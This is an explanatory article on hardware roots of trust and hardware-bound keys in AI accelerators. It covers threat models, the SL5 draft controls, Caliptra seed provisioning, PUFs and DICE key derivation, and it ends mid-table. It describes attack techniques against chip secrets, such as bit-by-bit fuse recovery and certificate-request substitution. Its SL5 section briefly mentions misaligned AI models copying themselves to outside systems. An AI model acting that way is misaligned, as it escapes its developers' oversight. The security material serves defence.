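# Hardware Roots of Trust and Hardware-Bound Keys in AI Accelerators

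## What a hardware root of trust is and what it must withstand

A hardware root of trust is a small part of a chip that holds secret keys and checks or records the software that the rest of the chip runs. Personal computers and servers have had them for years. AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, now have them too, for example in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. An accelerator can use the keys in its root of trust to prove to a remote party which chip it is and which software controls it.

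A root of trust gets its name from being the start of a chain of checks. Each program can check the next before it starts, but whatever runs first has nothing beneath it to check it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions in its glossary entry *roots of trust*. One describes highly reliable components that perform critical security functions, and the other is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." The shorter definition is more useful for judging a design because it makes the assumption of trust explicit. If the root misbehaves, nothing built on top of it can be relied on to reveal the fault.

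### A stolen administrator account

Suppose a company runs a language model on a server with eight accelerators. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are stored encrypted on a disk. The decryption key is in a file that only the model-serving program may read. An attacker then tricks an administrator into revealing a password.

File permissions do not stop an attacker with administrator access from copying the key and the encrypted weights and decrypting the weights elsewhere. The copy keeps working even after the company evicts the attacker. Locking the key file with a passphrase helps little, because the program has to hold the unlocked key in memory to use it, and an administrator can read that memory too. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) gives the general reason: a protection rooted in software depends on every component underneath it, and a vulnerability in any one of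 them can undo it.

An accelerator can hold a private key that no command will return. Software on the host, the server that drives the accelerator, can ask the chip to use the key, for example to sign a report on the chip's firmware, but it gets back only the result. An attacker with the administrator's account can make the same requests for as long as the break-in lasts but, if the design works, cannot copy the key and keep using it after losing access to the server.

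Keeping a key inside the chip does not by itself protect the weights. If the host decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator unencrypted, an attacker can copy them without any key. The chip's key becomes useful when a separate machine holds the decryption key and sends it to the chip over an encrypted channel that the host cannot read, and only after the chip has proved its identity and what firmware it is running. This protection assumes that the chip's own key stays inside it, but an attacker might extract that key through a firmware flaw or with a well-equipped laboratory.

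### The cryptography in brief

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output, so the hash of a piece of firmware serves as its fingerprint. Engineers call this fingerprint a measurement when a chip records it before running the firmware.

A key pair consists of a private key and a matching public key, and it is infeasible to work out the private key from the public one. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If a single bit of the message changes, the check fails. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, in this case a chip.

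A hardware key needs a certificate to show that it came from hardware. The Trusted Computing Group is the industry consortium that specifies the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component common in PCs and servers. Each TPM has an identifying key pair called the endorsement key. The consortium's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) states that without certification by a trusted party, this key is no different from one that ordinary software could generate. Someone could create a key pair on a laptop and claim that it is stored in a GPU, and only the manufacturer's signature would distinguish a real GPU key from theirs.

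Key derivation computes new keys from a secret and some further input:

k = KDF(s, c)

Here s is the secret, c is the context and KDF is the key derivation function. The same s and c always give the same k, a change to either gives an unrelated key, and someone who learns k cannot work back to s. A chip can thus store one secret and recompute its other keys at every start. NVIDIA's GPUs use this method to tie a key to firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these GPUs, describes how the chip combines a secret fixed in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to produce its attestation key, which it uses to sign statements about itself. If the firmware changes, the same chip produces a different key.

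"Hardened credential" is a descriptive phrase for keys that a chip holds or derives internally and that the host's software should never be able to read. The standards use the term device identity instead. *P802.1AReg Support for ML-DSA*, the IEEE project to update the device-identity standard 802.1AR, uses the phrase "unique per-device identifiers", or DevIDs. NVIDIA calls it the Device Identity Key, and the TPM's endorsement key serves much the same purpose. Under any of these names, a device identity key is the long-lived private key that identifies one chip and that the manufacturer vouches for.

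### Firmware, boot ROM, fuses and confidential virtual machines

Firmware is software that a device keeps in its own nonvolatile memory, so it survives when the power goes off, as NIST explains. An accelerator has a lot of firmware, which starts the chip, manages its memory and controls which commands from the host take effect. The manufacturer replaces it occasionally to fix faults.

The boot ROM is the first code a processor runs. The factory fixes it in the silicon, and nobody can patch it afterwards. This helps protect it from tampering but makes a mistake in it a serious problem.

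An e-fuse is a tiny element on the chip that changes permanently to store one bit. A few hundred e-fuses can hold a secret random number, though there are other ways to store such a number. E-fuses can also hold the hash of a manufacturer's public key, which the boot ROM can use to check firmware.

The last piece is the confidential virtual machine, which runs on the host's processor. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and the hypervisor, the program that runs them all, can normally read everything in their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with keys that neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system holds. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions, and AMD's server processors have their own. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026),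 NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU by encrypting the link between it and the processor. NVIDIA offers the mode on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPU, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*.

### Four jobs under one name

The term "root of trust" covers several functions, and a chip can do one of them well and another badly. The Trusted Computing Group requires three separate roots in a trusted platform, for measurement, storage and reporting. Checking firmware before it runs is another function.

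Checking means refusing to run code without a valid signature. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre operators and suppliers share hardware designs, expects each server component to anchor a public key securely and use it to verify the signature on its firmware.

Measuring means recording the hash of whatever code starts. This is useful even after the chip has checked the code's signature. Suppose a manufacturer signs version 1 of its firmware, discovers a hole and ships version 2. Version 1's signature is still valid, so an attacker who controls the host can reinstall it, and it will pass the check unless the chip has some other rule against old versions. The recorded hash will show that version 1 started. This is roughly why the Trusted Computing Group considers it often necessary to record both who signed the code and exactly which code it was, because trusted suppliers sometimes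 ship vulnerable software and somebody has to be able to revoke it.

Reporting means signing those measurements for a remote verifier, which compares them with a policy. This exchange is called remote attestation. An attacker who cannot read the attestation key might still give the chip a forged report to sign. TPMs block this by starting every genuine report with a reserved value. An attestation key can sign only digests that the TPM itself has computed, and the TPM will not approve outside data for signing if it begins with that value. The verifier must also grant or withhold something based on the result, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains, because reports that are logged but never read have no effect on security.

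Storing means keeping private keys inaccessible to everything else on the machine. Reporting is useful only if the attestation key stays private, because anyone with a copy can sign false reports from a laptop, without an accelerator.

Some designs divide the work further. OpenPRoT, an open project for root-of-trust firmware, lists separate roots for identity, measurement, update and recovery.

### Four attackers

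Whether a key is "secure" depends on who is trying to get it. Four attackers, in rising order of access, cover most of what designers argue about:

- Unprivileged software runs on the host with an ordinary user's rights. It can send work to the accelerator through the normal driver, but it cannot replace the driver or load firmware.
- An attacker with full control of the host commands the operating system, the hypervisor and the drivers. This attacker can read ordinary memory, offer the accelerator any firmware image, record and replay messages between the chip and the outside world, and reset the machine at will.
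- An attacker with brief physical access has minutes or hours at the server. A technician or a burglar might swap a card, clip a probe to a connector or rewrite a memory chip on the board, while leaving the accelerator's silicon intact.
- A laboratory or a corrupted factory can get at the silicon itself. A laboratory can open the package and read or disturb the circuits. Someone inside the factory can copy secrets as the machines write them, or alter the design.

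These categories of attacker can overlap. Someone running unprivileged software may gain control of the whole host through a driver flaw, and a thief who steals a card has enough time to attack it in a laboratory. Taking a chip apart usually yields only that chip's secrets, while an attacker who compromises a factory could collect the secrets of every chip that passes through it.

Hardware-bound keys exist for cases where an attacker has full control of the host, but how well they protect the workload depends on whose access the attacker has. NVIDIA's confidential computing documentation describes a deployment in which the tenant runs the entire host. The infrastructure's owner is outside the trust boundary, but the tenant's own administrators are inside it, so the stolen account in the example above would defeat the protection. In another deployment, the tenant has only a confidential virtual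 machine, whose boundary separates the workload from the host's privileged software. A stolen host account then gives an attacker much less, though an attacker who logs in as administrator inside the virtual machine is still past the boundary.

### What the SL5 draft standard asks of accelerators

The strictest public specification for this problem is probably the one from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and is hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the effort started from RAND Corporation research that identified 38 ways to attack an AI developer's model weights and defined five levels of security against them. Level 5, the highest, is meant to withstand the most capable states.

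*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), the task force's first draft, plans for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. The operation can last years, spend up to $1 billion, and use a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades. Such an adversary can be all four attackers at once. The draft also treats misaligned AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems as a kind of insider, but it contains no measures specific to them.

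The aim is for leading AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on what takes longest to obtain. Chips are high on that list because their security features must be in the design before it goes to production.

The draft is written as additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls and keeps the catalogue's numbering. Five controls directly concern keys and firmware. They apply to accelerators in "Weight Enclaves", the isolated networks where a company's most sensitive models run.

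| Control | What the accelerator must do |
| --- | --- |
| IA-3 | Authenticate itself with cryptography anchored in a hardware root of trust, including to other accelerators, without relying on the host; sign its boot measurements so that a remote party can check them |
| SC-28(3) | Keep its keys in a dedicated secure element closed to the host; carry an identity key provisioned in hardware, for example in e-fuses |
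| SI-7(9) | Verify its boot process by hardware-based means and store the measurements for attestation |
| SI-7(10) | Accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even when an attacker has full access to the host |
| SI-7(15) | Verify a signature on all code before running it, down to the individual routines that make up a workload |

The draft mentions e-fuses only as an example, so a chip that protects its identity key in another way could also comply. Thiergart and colleagues call the resulting identity "unforgeable", which seems too strong, because anyone who extracts the key can forge the identity. A billion-dollar adversary may well try to extract it, so the draft has separate tamper-protection requirements.

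Under the firmware rule, an attacker gains nothing by controlling the host, but the manufacturer becomes a much more attractive target. If every accelerator accepts whatever the manufacturer signs, anyone who steals the signing key, or can compel the manufacturer to use it, can produce firmware that all of those chips will run.

SI-7(15) goes furthest beyond ordinary secure boot. Even if every routine on the chip has a valid signature, a hostile host may still choose the order in which they run, and a sequence of individually harmless steps could move secret data to where the host can read it. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest either having firmware enforce an approved sequence or merging the steps into larger routines and verifying each as a whole. They leave open whether either approach is feasible for real training and inference work.

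The same draft requires accelerators to block the host from accessing their memory, and it reports that current commercial products do not meet all of its requirements. Buyers are to test a sample of chips before accepting delivery to confirm, among other things, that attestation yields valid proofs and that the chips reject unsigned code. The draft also leaves open whether accelerators that can pass these tests will be on sale in time.

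## Creating the secret and storing it in the chip

A chip derives its keys from a secret random number, usually called the unique device secret (UDS), which a machine at the factory or the chip itself creates during manufacture. Someone who kept a copy of the UDS could impersonate the chip, and the owner would have no sign that a copy existed because the real chip would still work normally.

Caliptra is probably the best public example of how to create this secret. It is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers build into larger data-centre chips, including processors, GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, maintains the design, which began in the Open Compute Project. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to the main specification, which lists commitments to use Caliptra in AMD's server chips and in Google's and Microsoft's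 own cloud chips (CHIPS Alliance, 2024).

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the factory process. A tester, the automated machine that checks newly made chips, first unlocks a blank chip and checks its circuits. It then puts the chip into a manufacturing state, in which the chip gets its secret and produces a certificate request. A separate signing machine turns the request into a certificate. Finally, the tester moves the chip into a production state, which closes most of its test access. The guide is only advice, and a company can use the Caliptra name without following it. It also leaves the security of the factory to the manufacturer.

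### Injecting the secret or generating it on the chip

The fuses of a Caliptra chip hold a 512-bit value called the UDS seed. Each time the chip powers on, it combines the seed with a key built into its design to get the UDS.

A machine outside the chip, such as a hardware security module (HSM), can generate the seed and send it in. An HSM is a tamper-resistant computer that generates and protects keys. Alternatively, the chip can generate the seed itself, an option that CHIPS Alliance added in version 2.0, in July 2025.

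CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the boot ROM specification, describes how to generate the seed on the chip. The tester sets a request bit through the chip's test port and resets the chip. The boot ROM checks that the chip is in its manufacturing state, takes 512 bits from the chip's random number generator and sends them to the fuse controller in pieces of 32 or 64 bits. It then sets another bit to indicate whether the write succeeded. The tester does not need access to the seed.

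Injection leaves more places where a copy of the seed could survive, including the HSM, the equipment that carried the seed to the chip, and any logs or backups. An employee or intruder with access to one of these machines could collect the seeds of every chip on the line. One seed could also be written into several chips by the same machines, by mistake or on purpose, and those chips would share an identity key. CHIPS Alliance asks chip makers to consider both possibilities when they analyse their factories.

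If the chip generates its own seed, a thief has to either read the fuses or tamper with the design before manufacture. A dishonest designer could, for instance, substitute a generator whose output looks random but is predictable to the designer.

A buyer can't distinguish any of these cases by examining the chip, because the seed and the certificate look the same whether or not someone kept a copy of the seed. Comparing the public keys of all the chips in a delivery would expose duplicates within it, but not a stolen list. The buyer has to rely on the manufacturer's account of the process and on audits, which may not cover the factory. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, reviewed Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware, including their protection of the UDS, and reported that the developers had correctly fixed every finding by 13 October 2023. The review did not cover any factory, and it came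 almost two years before Caliptra could generate its own seed.

On-chip generation is still the better choice because it avoids copies that would otherwise exist even in an honest factory. Caliptra also lets an owner mix in their own random value after delivery, in case the UDS leaked earlier.

### When the random numbers are not random enough

Both methods depend on a good source of randomness. Suppose a manufacturer makes n chips, each with a secret that is equally likely to take any of 2^b values. The expected number of pairs with the same secret is roughly:

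n² / (2 × 2^b)

For ten million chips with sound 256-bit secrets, the expected number of pairs that share a secret is about 4 × 10^-64. At that size, it is practically equal to the probability that any two chips share a secret, and the risk is negligible. Caliptra's 512-bit seeds make it even smaller.

Now suppose a faulty generator still produces long numbers but expands each one from a starting value of only 40 random bits. There are then about 1.1 trillion possible secrets, and the same ten million chips would contain about 45 pairs with matching secrets.

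The matching pairs are the smaller problem. An attacker who understands the fault can go through all 1.1 trillion candidates, compute the public key that each would produce and look it up in a list of the manufacturer's certificates. A single pass covers all ten million chips. If one processor core can test 10,000 candidates a second, a thousand cores finish in about 30 hours. (On a Caliptra chip, the attacker would also need the key that turns the seed into the UDS.)

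The manufacturer is much more likely than a buyer to notice this fault. After about 1.2 million chips, it is more likely than not that two have the same public key, so a manufacturer that compares the public keys in all its certificate requests should find a match. A buyer with 10,000 chips has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing one.

Caliptra tests its noise source for failures. One test fails if an input wire repeats the same bit 41 times in a row, which a fair source would do about once in a trillion tries. Another fails if a block of samples contains far too many or too few 1s. In production, the boot ROM locks the settings of these tests so nobody can loosen them later.

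The tests would catch a noise source that has died or become heavily biased, but not necessarily the 40-bit fault. If the noise is fine but a later stage keeps only 40 bits of it, the output can still pass any ordinary statistical test. Finding this kind of fault requires reviewing the whole path from the noise source to the fuses and taking measurements on the actual chip. The measurements are necessary because CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* gives only an interface for the physical noise source, which each chip maker has to supply.

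### Writing and locking the fuses

A fuse bit changes in one direction only. In Caliptra, an unprogrammed bit reads as 0 and a programmed bit as 1, and a 1 can never return to 0. Such a memory still needs further protection against writing.

An attacker who can't read the seed but can still program its fuses can recover it one bit at a time. The attacker burns the first bit, restarts the chip and asks for its public key. The key changes if the bit was a 0 and stays the same if it was already a 1. After repeating this for all 512 bits, the attacker knows the original seed. The chip is ruined because its seed is now all ones, but the attacker can imitate the original.

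The factory therefore has to lock the seed immediately after writing it. Caliptra's fuse memory is divided into partitions, each with space for a digest, which is a short check value computed from the partition's contents. Once the digest is written, the partition can never be programmed again, except to erase the secret by setting all its bits to 1 when an owner retires the chip. The boot ROM triggers the digest write as soon as it has written the last piece of the seed.

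Locking the secret fuses against writing does not prevent them from being read. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) requires that in a production chip only hardware can read these fuses directly, not the firmware or the boot ROM. A fixed circuit carries the seed from the fuses to the root of trust, so a firmware bug alone should not expose the seed.

### E-fuses, antifuses and physically unclonable functions

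Caliptra's specifications use the term "fuses" but leave the choice of memory to the chip maker. The two common kinds are e-fuses and antifuses. An e-fuse starts as a narrow conducting strip, and a strong current displaces its material until the strip conducts poorly. An antifuse starts as an open circuit, and a high voltage forms a conducting path through a very thin insulating layer.

E-fuses and antifuses are indistinguishable to software but not under laboratory inspection. The damage to an e-fuse can be large enough to see under a microscope once someone has stripped away the layers above it. The path through an antifuse is far smaller and leaves little to see, so reading it usually takes more elaborate equipment. In both cases, the secret remains in the silicon when the power is off, so an attacker who steals a chip can take as long as necessary to look for it.

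A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the secret in this way. It is a circuit whose output depends on tiny differences between components that were meant to be identical. One type compares ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that switch back and forth continuously. Two oscillators with the same design run at slightly different speeds, and comparing them to see which is faster can produce one bit. The results differ from chip to chip, and even the manufacturer can't choose them.

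The output is noisy, however. If two oscillators run at nearly the same speed, a temperature change may reverse which one is faster. A cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct the errors, using stored, non-secret "helper data".

For example, suppose the chip must protect a key bit with the value 1, and seven PUF bits read 0110100. The chip repeats the key bit seven times to get 1111111 and combines the two strings with exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever they differ. The result, 1001011, is the helper data. At a later start, the PUF bits read 0110110, with one bit wrong. Combining this with the helper data in the same way gives 1111101, and a majority vote recovers the 1.

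Someone who reads the helper data learns that the PUF bits were either 0110100 or 1001011, but not which. This is safe only if both are equally likely. If the circuit usually produces more ones than zeros, the helper data reveal part of the key.

The majority vote fails if four or more of the seven bits are wrong. If each bit has an independent 5% chance of error, the probability of failure is:

P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(7−k), for k from 4 to 7

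This comes to about 0.00019, or 0.02% per key bit, which sounds acceptable. But a 256-bit key needs every bit to be right:

1 − (1 − 0.00019)^256 ≈ 0.05

So the chip would compute the wrong key about once in every twenty starts. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, nearly 500 would fail to prove their identity after each restart.

Thirteen copies of each bit would reduce the failures to about one start in 3,800, but would require 3,328 PUF bits per key. Combining repetition with a second code is more efficient. BCH, a standard error-correcting code, can add 27 check bits to the 256-bit key and then correct any three errors in the resulting 283 bits. With seven copies of each of those bits, the chip needs only 1,981 PUF bits and fails about once in three million starts.

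Real PUFs can have error rates below 5%. *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT* (Sisinni, Ferro et al., 2026) describes a root of trust for small embedded devices built around a ring-oscillator PUF. Repeated readings of the same PUF differed in 0 to 2% of their bits. When the circuit skipped the least reliable tenth of its comparisons, the range fell to 0 to 0.2%. At 0.2%, the plain seven-fold code would fail only about once in seven million starts. The paper's design used repetition codes of 5 to 13 copies and recovered a 512-bit key correctly in a million trials.

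These are good results, but they don't show how a PUF would behave in a large accelerator. Sisinni and colleagues used reprogrammable chips and mainly measured ten copies of the circuit on a single board. Their tests under varying conditions covered three boards at 10 to 50 °C, and a data-centre GPU under load gets hotter than that. They also assumed that an attacker could obtain the helper data but never the raw PUF output, and they did not examine how much the correction process might leak.

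The main advantage of a PUF is that nobody outside the chip has to handle the secret. Sisinni and colleagues describe their PUF-based identities as unknown even to the manufacturer. This is true only if the chip does all the initial measurement internally. A test mode that sends raw PUF readings to the factory's equipment would let the factory keep a copy of the secret, as it could with an injected seed.

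For an accelerator, fuses are the simpler choice because they return the same bits at every start. CHIPS Alliance permits a PUF as the source of the UDS and also suggests using one to protect the seed in the fuses.

### What obfuscation adds

At each start from power-off, Caliptra's hardware treats the seed in its fuses as encrypted data and decrypts it with a 256-bit obfuscation key to produce the UDS. It then clears the key and the seed from its registers. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, the chip maker wires the obfuscation key into the circuit late in the design, ideally just before completing it, so that few people know the key.

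If the chip generates its own seed, nobody has to encrypt it first. The boot ROM writes a random number to the fuses, and decrypting that number produces a UDS that is just as random. A machine that injects a seed, or a laboratory that reads one from the fuses, still can't compute the UDS without the obfuscation key.

This division is useful because different companies often handle different stages of manufacture. The foundry, which makes the silicon, receives the design and could work out the obfuscation key from it, but the chips usually have no seeds yet at that stage. The company that tests and packages the chips may handle the seeds, but it doesn't need to see the design. The two companies could recover the secrets if they worked together. The OpenTitan project, which develops an open design for security chips, explicitly assumes that the foundry does not collude with the test company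 to attack device authentication, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Open Se Cura, a Google hardware project.

The weakness is that every chip of the same design has the same obfuscation key. An attacker can buy one chip, take it apart and look for the key in the wiring. CHIPS Alliance points out that the loss of a single part will not alarm anyone, and tells designers to assume that any key shared this way has a low value that falls to zero within "a number of quarters".

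An attacker with a leaked obfuscation key still needs a chip's seed to compute its UDS, and has to get the seed from the fuses or from someone's records. But the leak makes old copies of seeds dangerous. If a factory's injection equipment logged the seeds, anyone with the log can now compute the UDS of every chip in it. The manufacturer can't replace the key in chips it has already sold, because the key is part of the silicon.

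Obfuscation is therefore an extra obstacle, and the fuses need to be hard to read even without it. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* justifies a similar scheme for its unlock codes on the grounds that someone who breaks into the fuses must also break a constant key to learn everything. A chip maker who wants more protection can drive Caliptra's obfuscation key from a PUF. Each chip then has its own key, so taking one apart reveals nothing about the others. With a PUF, though, an uncorrected error would change the UDS.

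### Getting a certificate for the public key

The chip now needs the manufacturer's certificate. Its boot ROM derives the device identity key pair from the UDS and builds a certificate signing request, a standard message that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key. The signature proves that the requester has the private key.

The tester reads the request through the test port and forwards it to an HSM, which holds the manufacturer's signing key and signs the certificate.

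The certificate is trustworthy only if the request came from a chip. Suppose an attacker controls a machine between the tester and the HSM. The attacker can generate a key pair on a laptop and replace the chip's request with one for that key. The new request's own signature is valid, and if the HSM signs the request, the attacker has a genuine certificate for a key that was never inside the chip. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 of Caliptra did not prevent this attack on its own.

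Version 2.0 adds a message authentication code (MAC) to each request, a tag that can only be computed with a secret key. The chip maker builds this 512-bit MAC key into the design alongside the obfuscation key, and the chip loads the MAC key only in the manufacturing state. The HSM checks the tag before it signs, so a substituted request from a laptop now fails because the attacker can't produce the right tag.

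This key has the same weakness as the obfuscation key, because every chip of the design shares it and the HSM's side needs it too. An attacker who extracts it from one chip and also gets into the factory's network could forge requests again. CHIPS Alliance advises manufacturers to keep that network isolated. Manufacturers can also compare the number of certificates with the number of chips made, which would expose extra certificates but not a one-for-one swap.

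The manufacturer issues two certificates per chip, one for a conventional elliptic-curve key and one for an ML-DSA key, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Their signatures take up 96 and 4,627 bytes, respectively. The certificates are public, so they can be stored in ordinary memory outside the root of trust. The manufacturer can't renew them, but they don't expire until the last day of the year 9999, so in practice the identity lasts as long as the chip.

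A large manufacturer with several factories would rather not keep its most important signing key in any of them. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) shows one solution, for the TPMs in the switch trays of its systems. A root authority certifies an intermediate authority at NVIDIA's headquarters, which certifies separate authorities for the manufacturing facilities. The facility authorities then sign the certificates of individual devices. A thief who steals one facility's signing key can forge device certificates only in that facility's name. But if NVIDIA then revoked the facility's authority, every genuine device certified under it would also lose its valid certification.

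### Closing the test and debug ports

A factory needs access to a chip's internals to find manufacturing faults. Most chips have a port called JTAG that lets an engineer stop the processor and inspect its memory. They also have scan chains, which link the chip's internal storage cells so that a tester can shift out their contents. An attacker with either kind of access could read the keys.

Caliptra's designers protect the obfuscation key and the certificate-request key in the circuit itself by forbidding scan chains on the cells that hold them. For everything else, the chip relies on life-cycle states, which it records in fuses. A chip can only move forward through these states, and many of the moves require a password-like token.

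| State | What it is for | What the test port can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | Blank chip | Life-cycle controller only |
| TestUnlocked | Circuit tests; writing the unlock tokens | Processors and scan chains |
| TestLocked | Closing access after tests | Life-cycle controller only |
| Manuf | Writing the seed; requesting the certificate | Life-cycle controller, plus a chip-level port if the maker enables it |
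| Prod or ProdEnd | Normal use | Life-cycle controller only |
| RMA | Analysing returned chips | Processors and scan chains |
| Scrap | Disposal, with the secrets erased | Life-cycle controller only |

The order of these states helps protect the UDS seed. The chip is most open during circuit tests, before it has a seed, and it gets one only after the scan chains have closed. The locked test states are also useful when chips travel between factories, because a thief who intercepts a shipment gets parts that don't work without a token.

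Manufacturers sometimes have to debug a chip that is already in service. A Caliptra chip in the Prod state opens its debug port only after a signed request. The boot ROM sends out the chip's identifier and a 384-bit random challenge, and the requester must sign both with keys whose hash is in the chip's fuses. Because the signature covers both values, it can't be used on another chip or reused later on the same one. A chip can have up to eight levels of debug access, each with its own keys.

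The manufacturer's debug keys are still an obvious target for theft, so the chip also protects its secrets from anyone who holds those keys. When the chip enters debug mode, the hardware clears the device secrets and substitutes fixed dummy values. Firmware must then trigger a second clearing before opening the debug port, in case a calculation was running during the first clearing and stored its result afterward. The engineer can then study the processor but should find no real keys in it.

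Returned chips are harder to protect, because the laboratory may need full access to find out what went wrong. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* requires a token and the erasure of everything the owner stored in the chip's flash memory before access opens. An OpenTitan chip in the PROD_END state can never enter the repair state, so a buyer who worries more about stolen secrets than about failure analysis might prefer chips in that state.

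Buyers can check the chip's life-cycle state, but not the seed's history. Caliptra puts the state into one of the certificates the chip generates at start-up, with a warning flag if the chip is still in manufacturing or has debugging enabled.

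## Deriving working keys from the secret

A finished chip has one permanent secret but needs several keys. It signs reports about its firmware, and it may also have to encrypt data that it will read again after a restart. The simplest design, using the fused secret itself as the private key for everything, would make any leak permanent. If a firmware bug exposed the key, the manufacturer could fix the bug but could not change the fused secret, and an attacker with the key could impersonate the chip for as long as it remained in service.

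Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), the technology for confidential virtual machines on AMD's server processors, originally signed its reports with a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which each processor computed from a fused secret alone. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) notes that nobody could revoke a CEK, so firmware updates did not help once an attacker had extracted it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that a processor's CEK was the same for every firmware version, and that the report gave the version only as an ordinary data field. Even if the current firmware had no bug, an attacker could install an old, vulnerable version, extract the key and then sign reports that claimed the newest version.

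A single key also can't serve conflicting purposes. The key used to attest to the firmware should change whenever the firmware changes, so that a key stolen from the old version can't be used to impersonate the new one. But the key that encrypts stored data should stay the same, or the first firmware update would make the data unreadable. Chips therefore use the fused secret only as an input for computing other keys.

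### Key derivation functions

Many designs build their key derivation function from HMAC, which applies a hash function H twice:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) ∥ H((k ⊕ b) ∥ m))

Here k is the secret, m is the message, a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ is exclusive-or and ∥ joins two strings. Nobody without k can predict the output or tell it from random bits. A standard method from NIST, called counter mode, repeats HMAC to produce as many bits as a key needs:

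block i = HMAC(k, i ∥ label ∥ 0 ∥ context ∥ length)

The label is a short string that describes the key's purpose, and the context can hold other inputs, such as a firmware hash. Caliptra's boot ROM uses the labels "idevid_ecc_key" and "idevid_mldsa_key" to derive two unrelated keys from one secret.

Deriving a key from a secret can't add randomness. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), no key derived from the UDS can be stronger than the UDS itself.

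### DICE, one layer at a time

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is the standard way to tie a chip's keys to its firmware. It is often a small routine in the boot ROM, and it runs at every reset:

1. The boot ROM hashes the first mutable code, which is the first replaceable firmware that will run after it.
2. It combines this hash with the UDS to get a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
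3. It blocks access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any remaining copies.
4. It starts the firmware it has just measured and gives it the CDI.

The calculation in step 2 is:

CDI = KDF(UDS, H(first mutable code))

The Trusted Computing Group now calls this code "First Measured Code", because on some devices nobody can change it. The group lets manufacturers either hash the two values together or use HMAC with the UDS as the key. It considers HMAC stronger, with about twice as many bits of security from the same hash function. Devices that use different methods remain compatible.

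Despite its name, the CDI is a secret. If malware replaces the first mutable code, it gets a different CDI, and it can't compute the genuine one because the UDS is no longer accessible. If a bug in the first mutable code exposes its CDI, fixing the bug changes the code's hash and therefore the CDI. An attacker with the old CDI can still imitate the chip running the old firmware, so verifiers have to stop accepting that version.

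The CDI does not cover the DICE routine. The standard allows manufacturers to build chips whose DICE routine they can update through a secure process, and such an update should not normally change the CDI. Anyone who could abuse that process could therefore replace the routine without changing the keys.

Each layer of firmware can do for the next layer what the boot ROM did for it:

CDI(n+1) = KDF(CDI(n), H(layer n+1))

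Layer n must then erase CDI(n) or block access to it. Otherwise, an attacker who had compromised layer n+1 could find CDI(n) in memory, put it into the formula with the hash of a clean version of layer n+1, and get the clean version's secret. *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed specification from Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, also forbids layer n from offering layer n+1 any service that uses CDI(n). Some layers, such as a hypervisor, keep running after they launch others and must protect their CDI for as long as they run.

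### Turning a secret into a certified key pair

A CDI is a string of random-looking bits, but signing needs a key pair. Software normally creates a key pair from fresh random numbers. A DICE chip instead uses the output of a key derivation function applied to the CDI, so it gets the same pair at every start and never has to store the private key.

For an elliptic-curve key, the private key is a whole number d between 1 and n − 1, where n is a fixed property of the curve. The public key is dG, the result of adding a standard point G to itself d times. The derived bits have to become a number in the right range without favouring some values over others. AMD's processors use a NIST method for this. They derive 56 bytes, read them as a large number c, and compute:

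d = (c mod (n − 1)) + 1

The curve needs only 48 bytes. If c were that short, taking the remainder could make some values of d noticeably more likely than others, but the 64 extra bits reduce this bias to almost nothing. Ed25519, the signature scheme that Pigweed recommends, is simpler because any 32 bytes can be the private key.

The new public key also needs a certificate. The manufacturer can't issue one every time the firmware changes, so the layer below issues it. In Pigweed's scheme, the boot ROM derives one key pair from the UDS and another from the CDI. It uses the UDS-derived private key to sign a certificate for the CDI-derived public key, destroys that private key, and only then starts the firmware. The manufacturer has already certified the UDS-derived public key at the factory, which completes the certificate chain.

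The certificate also contains the firmware's measurement, which a verifier can trust because the boot ROM took and signed it before the firmware ran. Malicious firmware can sign false claims with its own private key, but it can't get a certificate containing another program's hash, because the only key that could sign that certificate no longer exists on the running chip.

Pigweed restricts these keys to signing certificates. If a chip needs to sign attestation reports, it creates a separate attestation key and certifies it. The chip usually has no trustworthy clock at this stage, so the certificates have no meaningful expiry date, and a verifier has to judge them by the measurements they contain.

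### Caliptra's identity ladder

Caliptra follows this scheme and adds a step for the chip's owner. NVIDIA's GPUs also combine a fused secret with firmware measurements, but Caliptra's specifications list every input.

| Key | Secret it comes from | Other inputs | Who certifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
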